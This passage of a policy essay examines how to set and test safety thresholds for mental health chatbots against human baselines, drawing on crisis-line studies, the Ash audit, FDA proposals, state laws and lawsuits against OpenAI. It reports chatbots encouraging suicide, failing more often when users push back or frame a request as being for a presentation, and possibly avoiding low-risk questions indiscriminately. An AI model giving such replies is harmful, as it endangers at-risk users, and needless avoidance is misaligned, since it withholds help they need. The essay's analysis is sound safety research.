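2. The true rates don't differ, so the bottom is 2² = 4, and the fraction is 637.5.
3. Multiplying by 6.18 gives about 3,940.

The developer therefore needs about 3,900 conversations each from counsellors and the chatbot. By comparison, Mishara and colleagues monitored 2,611 calls in all.

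The chatbot can't pass if it fails 17% of its test conversations, because its true failure rate could be higher. If the counsellors fail 15% of theirs, the chatbot can fail no more than about 15.7%. With only 200 conversations in each group, the limit would be about 11%, and a chatbot just as good as the counsellors would pass only one time in seven.

Even 3,900 conversations per group may be too few, because conversations with the same counsellor resemble one another. If counsellors were as consistent as the 20 in the earlier example, the developer would need nearly 1,600 counsellors with ten conversations each. Drug regulators also normally expect significance at the one-sided 2.5% level, which would raise the 3,900 to about 5,000.

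A wider margin makes testing much cheaper. In an example by Marley-Zagar, White and colleagues (2023), in *artbin*, a margin of 5 points and a success rate of 90% require only 457 people per group. Developers will be tempted to choose a margin that makes the test affordable. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) rejects this. It says researchers should admit when a trial of feasible size can't rule out a difference that matters to patients, and shouldn't widen the margin because they expect the new treatment to have other advantages. By that rule, a developer can't widen its margin by a point because its chatbot is available at night. Regulators can weigh that benefit in the overall decision.

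Not every trial has followed this rule. Marley-Zagar and colleagues describe a tuberculosis trial whose researchers accepted a margin of 10 points because the new treatment was shorter. A patient can weigh a shorter treatment against a slightly lower chance of cure, but a suicidal user doesn't know that the chatbot is allowed a 2-point margin for missing the danger.

A pass also depends on how well the comparison group did. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) warns that similar results can mean that both drugs worked or that neither did. The point applies to any baseline, though the guidance doesn't cover safety. If the counsellors were exhausted or badly trained that month, matching them is little evidence that the AI is safe.

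Careless grading creates a similar problem by making the two groups look more alike. If graders misjudge a random fifth of conversations, a true gap of 3 points shrinks to 1.8, which is within the margin. Clinicians disagree about replies often enough to make this a real risk.

### Rare and grave failures

A chatbot that encouraged suicide once in every thousand conversations would do so about four times in this test. That would add 0.1 percentage points to its failure rate, which is negligible compared with a margin of 2 points.

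Developers therefore need a separate test for grave failures, in which they hope to see none at all. A clean record still leaves some risk, and the rule of three estimates how much. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To see why, suppose that the true rate is p. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ, and the highest plausible p is the one that makes this chance 5%:

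(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons whose published series contained no catastrophic injuries to blood vessels. Depending on the size of the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in their trials.

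To show that its chatbot encourages suicide in fewer than one in 10,000 crisis conversations, a developer would need 30,000 conversations without a case. For one in 100,000, it would need 300,000. Transluce's 50,000 simulations covered 77 model variants, or about 650 conversations each if divided evenly. Finding no failures in 650 conversations would rule out only failure rates above about one in 220. A single failure in n conversations would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

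The trials also have to be independent, so repeated runs of the same few messages don't count.

The two kinds of failure need separate thresholds mainly because, in a combined rate, fewer failures of one kind can offset more of the other. Suppose counsellors fail 15% of the time, always by leaving out a question, while a chatbot leaves it out in 10% of conversations and encourages suicide in another 1%. The chatbot's total is lower, at 11%, but nobody should release it. The two kinds of failure also call for different responses. A developer can count omitted questions and work to reduce them, but a single reply that urges suicide is reason to stop, find the cause and restart the test.

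### One chatbot, several thresholds

The developer's chatbot in the earlier example asks about suicide in 79% of conversations, so it fails to ask in 21%. The table shows the failure rate that would be allowed with each comparison group as the baseline, using the same 2-point margin.

| Comparison | Failed to ask | Highest rate allowed | Chatbot at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Lifeline policy (a written standard) | – | 0% | Fails |
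| Therapists | 7% (inappropriate replies to written messages) | 9% | Fails |
| Californian Lifeline counsellors, 2014 | 23% | 25% | Passes |
| American crisis-line helpers, 2003–2004 | 50.5% | 52.5% | Passes |
| Friends and relatives, Australia, 2025 | 27% to 58% | 29% to 60% | Passes |
| Hostile strangers | Not measured, presumably nearly all | Almost any rate | Passes |

The choice of group changes the limit by 50 points or more, while raising the margin from 2 points to 5 changes it by only 3. Choosing a convenient group therefore affects the limit much more than adjusting the margin afterward.

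Some of these limits are very uncertain. The therapists' 7% comes from a different task, although it is the figure people tend to quote. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a proposed test for AI systems to pass before they support caregivers, cites it beside a failure rate of about 20% for chatbots. The Californian figure comes from only part of a sample of 241 calls, so the true limit could easily be several points lower, and the chatbot would then fail.

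The counterfactual baseline sets a limit on outcomes instead of questions. In the invented example with 600 isolated and 400 connected users, about 51% would have seen their crisis ease within a week without the chatbot. The chatbot therefore does more harm than good if more than about 49% are still in crisis after a week. That limit would change with the share of isolated users, even if the chatbot's replies stayed the same.

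### From a rate to a number of people

A percentage doesn't show how many people a fault will reach. For that, an assessor multiplies three numbers:

failures per week = weekly users × share at risk × failure rate

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of the second number. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026 but gave no new shares, so the table applies the October 2025 shares to the newer total.

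| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million |

Adding the rows together would double-count users who show more than one kind of sign. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports the familiar figures of 1.2 million and 560,000, which come from applying the same shares to an earlier total of 800 million users. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates could change significantly.

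If each of the 1.35 million people had one such conversation and ChatGPT failed 15% of the time, it would fail about 200,000 people a week. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, it would still fail 13 or 14 people a week.

The actual failure rate is not public. OpenAI's automated tests scored an updated GPT-5 as 91% compliant with its desired behaviour on difficult suicide and self-harm conversations. OpenAI says that error rates on these deliberately difficult conversations don't represent average traffic, so multiplying 1.35 million by the remaining 9% would not give the number of failures a week. It estimates that the update cut undesired responses in real traffic by 65%. Without the starting rate, this could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

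### What 20,000 real conversations show

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, looked for failures in real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the company helped fund a fifth author's research. The researchers randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data. A conversation counted as a failure if it contained signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the user received no crisis resources.

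Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot can give a crisis number, and a separate classifier scans the user's messages and can display a banner with resources. For the audit, a language model checked every conversation for signs of risk and flagged 800. The classifier had already caught 456 of these. Psychologists read the other 344 and found real risk in 80, and Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of those. All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one of them, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact another person but gave no crisis number.

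Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or three in 800. But the 800 include 264 conversations in which psychologists found no risk. Among the at-risk conversations that the audit found, Ash's failure rate was between 0.6% and 3.8%. The lower figure (three of 536) assumes that all 456 conversations caught by the classifier involved real risk, and the higher figure (three of 80) assumes that none did.

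The language model might also have missed some users. To check, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the software had decided. They found risk in six, and Ash had provided resources in all six. By the rule of three, failures occur in at most 0.5% of all conversations. Because only 1% of the conversations contained risk, that limit would still allow failures in half of the at-risk conversations. The exact formula, applied to the six at-risk conversations alone, gives an upper limit of 39% of such conversations. A chatbot developer should therefore set the threshold as a share of at-risk conversations and sample enough of them to test it.

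Ash's failure rates in testing and in use measure different things. Ash gave harmful responses to 6.2% of prompts in a published test on suicide, eating disorders and drug use. The audit found three failures in 20,000 real conversations, or 0.015%, which is about 400 times lower, but it counted missing crisis resources rather than harmful content. About 99% of those conversations contained no sign of suicide or self-harm, while every test prompt was about a dangerous subject. The test also left out the classifier and its banner.

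The comparison is closer for self-harm alone. Ash gave harmful responses to 0.4% of self-harm prompts, rising to 10% when the researchers added that the answer was for a presentation. This range includes the 0.6% to 3.8% found in real at-risk conversations. So the study doesn't establish that Ash is safer in use than in tests, and it gives developers no factor for converting one rate into the other.

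Tests can miss differences between models and signs of risk in real conversations. Ash and all six general-purpose models scored close to 100% on two of the four published test sets, so scores on those sets no longer distinguish them. One real user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, which few test designers would have thought of. The classifier didn't flag the code, but the chatbot interpreted it correctly and gave crisis resources.

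### Why equal rates may not mean equal safety

If the developer solves these problems and its chatbot fails exactly as often as counsellors do, the most obvious remaining difference is scale. The 988 line received about 19.1 million contacts in a little over three years, or roughly 110,000 a week, including many from people who weren't suicidal. At a 15% failure rate, it would fail about 17,000 of them a week, compared with ChatGPT's 200,000. Scale doesn't justify a stricter limit by itself, because an individual user runs the same risk in either case and successes multiply along with failures. But it does make each improvement worth more. Reducing ChatGPT's failure rate by one percentage point would help about 13,500 people a week, which justifies far more testing than a small service could afford.

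A chatbot is also more likely to fail the same people repeatedly. A caller whom one counsellor fails can ring back and reach another. A chatbot might handle most users perfectly but fail every time with the 15% who describe their distress indirectly, and those users wouldn't get a better answer by trying again.

An average can hide such a group. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers and found that, without a prompt designed for teenagers, they failed in 52% of the cases involving indirect suicide risk. A developer that wanted equal assurance for adults and teenagers would need about 3,900 conversations per group for adults and another 3,900 per group for teenagers.

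Long conversations also make it important to specify whether the failure rate is per reply, per conversation or per user. If one reply in 1,000 is dangerous, and replies are independent, a user who receives 100 replies has nearly a 10% chance of seeing at least one dangerous reply. Some people talk to a chatbot every day for months, far longer than a crisis call lasts. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. It later reported more than 95% reliability on long conversations chosen for their difficulty.

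Users also push back against limits. When the simulated teenagers in *SAFE-Teen* did so, the chatbots' failure rate rose by 11.8 percentage points on mental health diagnosis and 9.7 on medication advice. A threshold should therefore apply to whole conversations with users who persist, and preferably to all the responses one person sees in a month.

A chatbot that recognises danger as often as a counsellor can still do less about it. Crisis lines can send emergency services as a last resort, but OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Alerts to other people may help, but they can also fail. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report that found such a failure. Sophie Rottenberg told no one but ChatGPT, as NPR reported, so nobody else could act on what it had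 recognised.

Accountability is also less clear for chatbots. A supervisor can retrain a counsellor or take them off the phones, but courts and state authorities are still working out who is responsible for a chatbot's failures. A Californian court has combined a number of mental health cases against OpenAI into one proceeding, and Condon reported in June 2026 that several states had subpoenaed the company over users' safety. Until responsibility is settled, an injured user doesn't have the same prospect of redress from a chatbot as from a human service with the same failure rate.

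### What counts in the chatbot's favour

Some differences favour the chatbot, which answers at once, at any hour. Studies of crisis lines usually grade only answered calls, so they leave out callers who never got through. If a line answers 90% of its callers and fails 15% of those, 23.5% of all callers get no adequate help. A developer could reasonably use that higher rate as its human baseline, as long as it also counts the times when its own service is down or a user has reached a message limit.

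Chatbots also leave complete records. Researchers monitored a few thousand crisis calls by listening to them live, while the Ash audit covered 20,000 conversations. Someone still has to read the conversations that may involve risk. The language model in that audit wrongly flagged about 0.8% of safe conversations. At that rate, if only 0.15% of a chatbot's conversations involved risk, about 85% of the flags would be false alarms. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review.

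The greatest advantage is that a developer can correct a fault for every user at once. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) added a safety layer to two general models. A classifier looks for risk in the conversation so far, a second model checks whether the risk is real, and the layer then gives the chatbot instructions based on clinical guidelines. Psychologists who didn't know which version they were reading judged the responses. The estimated chance of a proper response to risk rose from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat.

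The conversations were synthetic, the estimates have wide margins of error, and most of the authors work for Sword Health, which developed the layer. Still, the improvement is much larger than any the ASIST trial found in counsellors' risk questions after training. Performance didn't decline in longer conversations, though the longest category began at only 19 turns.

Because of the same central control, a bad update can introduce a fault everywhere overnight. A release threshold is therefore useful only if the developer retests the chatbot against it after each significant change.

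### An absolute limit instead

Some people would hold a product to a fixed limit on harm, however badly humans perform. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports a verdict of this kind from Common Sense Media, which found that the chatbot failed in five key areas. A parent can understand that verdict without knowing how a school counsellor would have performed.

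There are good reasons to use an absolute limit. Human baselines can be low, out of date or missing, and a company that can measure and fix a fault has little excuse for justifying it by comparison with tired volunteers who couldn't. An absolute limit also removes the temptation to choose a weak comparison group. It is clearly right for grave failures, because no sensible threshold would be based on how often helpers told callers to go ahead in 2003 and 2004.

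Someone still has to choose the limit. Zero is a good aim, but no amount of testing can prove that a model has reached it. Suppose that a developer with 1.35 million at-risk conversations a week decides to tolerate no more than one grave reply a month. The limit is then about one in 6 million conversations, and by the rule of three, the developer would need nearly 18 million test conversations without a grave reply to show that the model meets it. It may be possible to simulate that many, but they would hardly represent 18 million different people. For an app with 1,000 at-risk conversations a week, the same monthly limit allows one grave reply in about 4,300 conversations, so each user has much weaker protection. Regulators would therefore need to limit the rate per conversation to protect individual users, as well as the total number of grave replies to protect the public.

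A limit on harm also favors models that avoid answering. Ash was among the most cautious models in the tests by Stamatis and colleagues. But when asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, it answered directly only 25% of the time, while GPT-5.1 always did. The researchers acknowledge that Ash's low rate of direct answers to low-risk questions could reflect careful judgement or indiscriminate avoidance.

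Absolute limits therefore work best for things a chatbot must never do. Perfection is unrealistic for things it should do, such as asking a question or keeping someone talking, but human performance at least shows what is achievable. A developer could require no grave failures in 30,000 varied test conversations, use a non-inferiority test to set the limit for omissions, and release the chatbot to a small share of users first. Those tests could not rule out a grave failure rate of up to one in 10,000, or 135 people a week at ChatGPT's scale, so the developer would have to keep auditing real conversations as the number of users grew.

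## Baselines that laws, courts and developers have adopted

Britain's Parliament has set a human baseline for self-driving cars. Under *Statement of safety principles* (2024), a section of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Most of the rules lawmakers have written for chatbots only imply a comparison with people, and some make none.

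### Careful drivers and average drivers

The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, proposed three possible standards for self-driving cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed beyond that. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, explains why careful is a higher standard than average. The average includes people who are drunk, distracted, or able to drive well but careless, so a car could beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

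Another aim of the Act is to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be, which is a counterfactual baseline. A car could meet the human standard and still fail this one. If robot taxis drove as well as any careful person but attracted passengers who used to take the train, collisions could rise because there would be more traffic. A competent chatbot could similarly do harm if it draws people away from their friends.

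Officials propose to examine a car's behaviour before release, including how well it anticipates hazards, and to report on the whole fleet every year afterwards. They decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because British deployments are too small to produce enough data and collision figures would arrive too late for the decision to authorise a car. If a developer compares its car with human drivers, the draft calls for data on unimpaired, attentive, law-abiding drivers in comparable places. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition, a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

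Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher on the Therabot trial, applied the comparison to chatbots at a November 2025 meeting of a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) committee. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that he cautioned against expecting perfection and noted that human performance is the benchmark for autonomous vehicles.

The driving analogy is useful against demands for perfection, but it doesn't help an assessor define "careful and competent". Most drivers who are not drunk or distracted drive well. Excluding distracted helpers from the American crisis lines of 2003 and 2004 would probably have made much less difference, because helpers there commonly did not ask about suicide. An assessor would therefore have to define a careful and competent helper as someone who follows a written standard that many trained helpers did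 not follow.

Drivers also have one task and one set of traffic laws, while a chatbot's role can change mid-conversation. Collisions are easier to count than chatbot failures, too. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, a US driverless taxi operator, that found its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Nobody can compile a similar figure for chatbots, because no accident record includes the users who quietly give up on finding help.

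### What the rules for chatbots require

The table shows the main American rules and proposals as they stood in late 2026.

| Rule or proposal | Comparison with people | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | Licensed professional | A professional must conduct therapy | In force |
| California SB 243 | None for the quality of replies | Crisis protocol, disclosure, later annual reports | In force, with reports from July 2027 |
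| New York companion law | None for the quality of replies | Crisis protocol, disclosure | In force |
| California AB 489 | Licensed professional, as a role AI may not claim | No false claim or hint of a licence | In force |
| FDA committee, 2025 | Clinicians, or a device with human involvement | Trials before sale, monitoring afterwards | Advice only |
| FDA discussion paper, 2026 | Panel of clinicians or median clinician | Exam and clinical testing before sale, monitoring afterwards | Discussion only |

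The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* is meant to ensure that qualified, licensed or certified professionals deliver therapy, and it counts unregulated AI systems as unqualified providers. Baker Botts' *Illinois Enacts First-in-the-Nation Guardrails on AI Therapy* explains that licensed therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling, keeping records and organising referrals, but the law separates these tasks from therapeutic interaction.

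This rule governs who provides therapy, so a chatbot couldn't lawfully replace a therapist even if it asked about suicide more reliably than human therapists do. The legislature did not object to all untrained help, since the Act's stated purpose includes respecting access to community-based and faith-based support. It is less clear how the Act applies to a general assistant, because the late-night user opened a chatbot to ask about bills and nobody had offered therapy.

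California and New York both require a crisis protocol. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* bars a company from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless the company maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires a protocol that includes "reasonable efforts" to detect and address such expressions and also refers users to a crisis service.

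Neither provision states how often the protocol must work or how well people do the same job. If the late-night reply came from a companion chatbot, it would probably satisfy both, because it gives a crisis number. Clinicians would first notice that the reply doesn't ask whether the user is thinking about suicide, but neither provision expressly requires the chatbot to ask.

The two states enforce their laws differently. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. California lets individuals sue for at least $1,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

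Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* adds that, from July 2027, Californian operators must report how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year. That number will be hard to interpret, because a company could raise it by giving a hotline number to everyone who mentions a bad day, and a low number could mean either that few users were at risk or that the company missed many who were. Regulators would learn more from an audit like the one of Ash, which looked for at-risk users who received no referral.

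The disclosure rules demand much less, and a chatbot can comply with all of them and still give terrible support. SB 243 requires a notice if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. The "reasonable person" here is the user who might be fooled, so the phrase sets no standard for the chatbot's advice. Under the California Legislature's *SB243 Companion Chatbots*, known minors must also get a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. AB 489 restricts only claims. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*, it bars AI developers from stating or implying that a licensed health professional is providing the output.

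The future of the state laws is also uncertain. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes a federal executive order that has led to debate over how far the federal government can limit state regulation of AI. The order lacks the force of an act of Congress, but states may delay their rules while courts settle the constitutional questions.

### The FDA's search for a comparison group

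The FDA committee discussed a hypothetical product, a prescription chatbot that treats depression in adults who aren't in therapy. The chair excluded widely available general-purpose tools from the meeting, so the committee's advice doesn't cover most of the chatbots that distressed people use.

Committee members wanted trials to use stronger comparators than a waiting list, and developers to count the safety events that a device misses. They considered over-the-counter use much riskier. Before a device could diagnose and treat people by itself, they would expect its diagnoses to closely match those of clinicians. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that trials may need to show that an autonomous device performs as well as one with human involvement. This would compare the device with people and software working together, a harder standard to meet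 than a waiting list and possibly harder than a clinician alone.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency is considering a "competency-based approach" inspired by how clinicians earn their credentials. According to DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), a device would first take an exam covering clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour, communication and how well it works for different populations. It would then be tested in clinical settings and monitored after sale.

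The paper suggests comparing many devices with either a panel of qualified clinicians or the median clinician in practice. The choice makes a large difference. If three clinicians each independently recognise a hidden suicide risk 80% of the time, the median clinician scores 80%, but a majority of the panel will be right about 90% of the time. A device that scored 85% would beat the median clinician but fall short of the panel. The FDA also leaves open whether generalists or specialists should supply the baseline. The gap between them could be wide for suicide risk, since the Italian general practitioners did far worse than the psychiatrists on SIRI-2.

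The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale if it can monitor devices more closely afterwards. This approach would suit rare failures, but omissions such as not asking about suicide are common enough to measure before sale.

None of this is binding yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as a request for early input, not draft guidance. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page from an app company, found no generative AI product for a mental health condition among the 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list in late September.

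### Careful companies, competent professionals and defective products

Courts decide cases without waiting for regulators to choose a baseline. If the late-night user had died, the family could have sued the developer under three legal theories, which involve very different comparisons.

In an ordinary negligence claim, the jury asks what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's position. When the defendant is a developer, the jury compares it with a careful company. The jury would consider whether the developer tested the model on indirect remarks about suicide, and what it did when the model failed to ask whether the user was suicidal. A survey of how often friends ask would be of little help. The user's family would also have to prove that the developer's carelessness contributed to the death.

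Professional negligence claims use a higher standard. Courts generally judge a psychologist by the skill of competent psychologists, which expert witnesses describe. A competent psychologist would probably have asked the late-night user about suicide. But this standard applies to practising professionals, so the family would first have to show that the developer had put its chatbot in that role. That would be difficult to show for an assistant someone had opened to ask about bills, and easier for a bot called "Licensed CBT Therapist".

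Strict product liability doesn't depend on how careful the developer was. A plaintiff has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm. In California, a design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits given the safer designs that were feasible. The first test doesn't require the chatbot to perform as well as an ordinary consumer would. The second, because it considers safer designs, comes close to comparing the chatbot with the best version its developer could reasonably have built.

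Evidence about people could still matter in a product case if the developer argues that its design benefits users who would otherwise have told no one.

### What the plaintiffs claim

The suits against OpenAI rely mainly on product liability and ordinary negligence. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that the Raine complaint uses the consumer-expectation test.

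McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a suit over the death of Zane Shamblin, 23, which alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. Blaming the upgrade suits a product claim because it attributes the harm to the company's design choices, not only to a chance bad reply.

In February 2026 the Superior Court of California in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a title that reflects their main legal theory. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' motion, which discussed eight of them. Five involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four include claims of negligence per se, in which the plaintiff argues that breaking a statute was itself negligent. The statute then replaces the hypothetical careful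 company as the standard for the defendant's conduct. If courts allow such claims under the companion laws, a missing crisis protocol could become strong evidence of negligence, though those laws came too late to apply to deaths in early 2025.

Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, and expects them to join the San Francisco proceeding. Their claims include product liability, negligence and deliberate encouragement of suicide.

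An epilepsy case comes closest to comparing a chatbot with a professional. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman who died allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing her medication. Even if a court agreed, the parents would still have to prove that the schedule caused her death.

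OpenAI has contested a duty to warn in a case over a shooting at Florida State University. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is harder to use in a suicide case where the user told the chatbot about the plan, although a company could still dispute what its staff knew.

The reported rulings against OpenAI have been procedural. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit against the company while related state proceedings continued. The suit concerns the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother. The judge doubted that the state case would resolve every issue, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Neither this order nor the coordination of the San Francisco cases decided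 whether ChatGPT was defective.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, with claims that included product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She allowed the product claims where they concerned defects in the app's design rather than ideas expressed in the conversations, and she declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided what an ordinary consumer should expect of a companion chatbot, so the ruling establishes only that such a claim can survive an early challenge.

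### What developers say they aim for

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its model, includes an "exemplary professional test". Under this test, Claude should consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways it differs from a person. For example, Claude often can't verify who it is talking to or pause to consult a colleague, and copies of the same model can repeat a mistake across many conversations.

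This sets a higher bar than matching the median clinician, but it is a written standard, not a human baseline. Nobody has measured how exemplary professionals perform on the conversations that Claude handles. The result of the test also depends on which profession the model uses. An exemplary debt adviser who read the late-night message would probably check whether the client was safe and suggest a crisis line. An exemplary psychologist would ask directly about suicide and follow up on the answer. The adjustments favour the psychologist's approach, because a system that can't see the client's face or phone a colleague has more reason to ask.

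OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, relies more on rules than on an imagined person. It sets something like a floor by forbidding models from encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania, and by directing them to support users' ties with other people. Clinicians have helped OpenAI define the desired behaviour in replies, so the 91% compliance it reported for GPT-5 is a score against a written standard rather than a comparison with clinicians.

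The same companies deny in their product terms that their chatbots fill a professional role. OpenAI tells users not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice, and Character.AI tells users that its characters are fictional. A company can honestly aim for a professional's care while denying that it provides a professional's service, but the disclaimer becomes less convincing if the product behaves like a therapist for months.

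### Whether a companion can be a mere tool

Companies that sell companionship have good reasons to want their products treated as ordinary software. Whether they succeed depends on the law involved.

They have the best chance with the FDA, because a product's status as a medical device depends largely on its intended use. At the 2025 meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI presented Ash as support for stress and relationship problems and asked the committee to affirm that such wellness products can remain low risk. He said the company repeatedly tells users that Ash can't diagnose them and that they must pair it with professional care. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, objected that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. The later audit of Ash supports her to some extent, since clinicians found signs of suicide or self-harm risk in 1% of a random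 sample of conversations. But the FDA has since moved towards Hull's position by loosening some limits on which digital tools qualify for its wellness exemption, according to MedTech Dive.

Relabelling a product is a less effective way to avoid New York's law. As Mitrani explains, the law covers systems that hold sustained, personalised conversations simulating a human relationship, so a company can't avoid it by calling its companion a productivity tool.

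Calling a chatbot a "tool" may help a family that brings a product liability case, because tools are products and can be defective. Character.AI, however, argued that its app was a service and that its output was speech. A company could therefore call its chatbot only software when a family compares it with a therapist, and speech when the family says it is defective. Each argument may have some merit, but if courts accepted both in full, they would have almost no standard for judging the chatbot.

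Disclaimers don't resolve this either. Every message in which a character claims to care about the user works against the notice that the character is fictional. At the FDA meeting, Tom Maddox argued that reminders alone can't overcome people's tendency to trust automated systems, and Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said that people often ignore frequent alerts.

A company that sells a chatbot as a friend should at least have to meet the guidelines written for friends, which include asking about suicide when there are signs of it. It should have to meet a clinician's standard only if it also presents the chatbot as a therapist or designs it to act like one. Dropping the word "companion" from its website without changing the chatbot shouldn't exempt the company from either standard.
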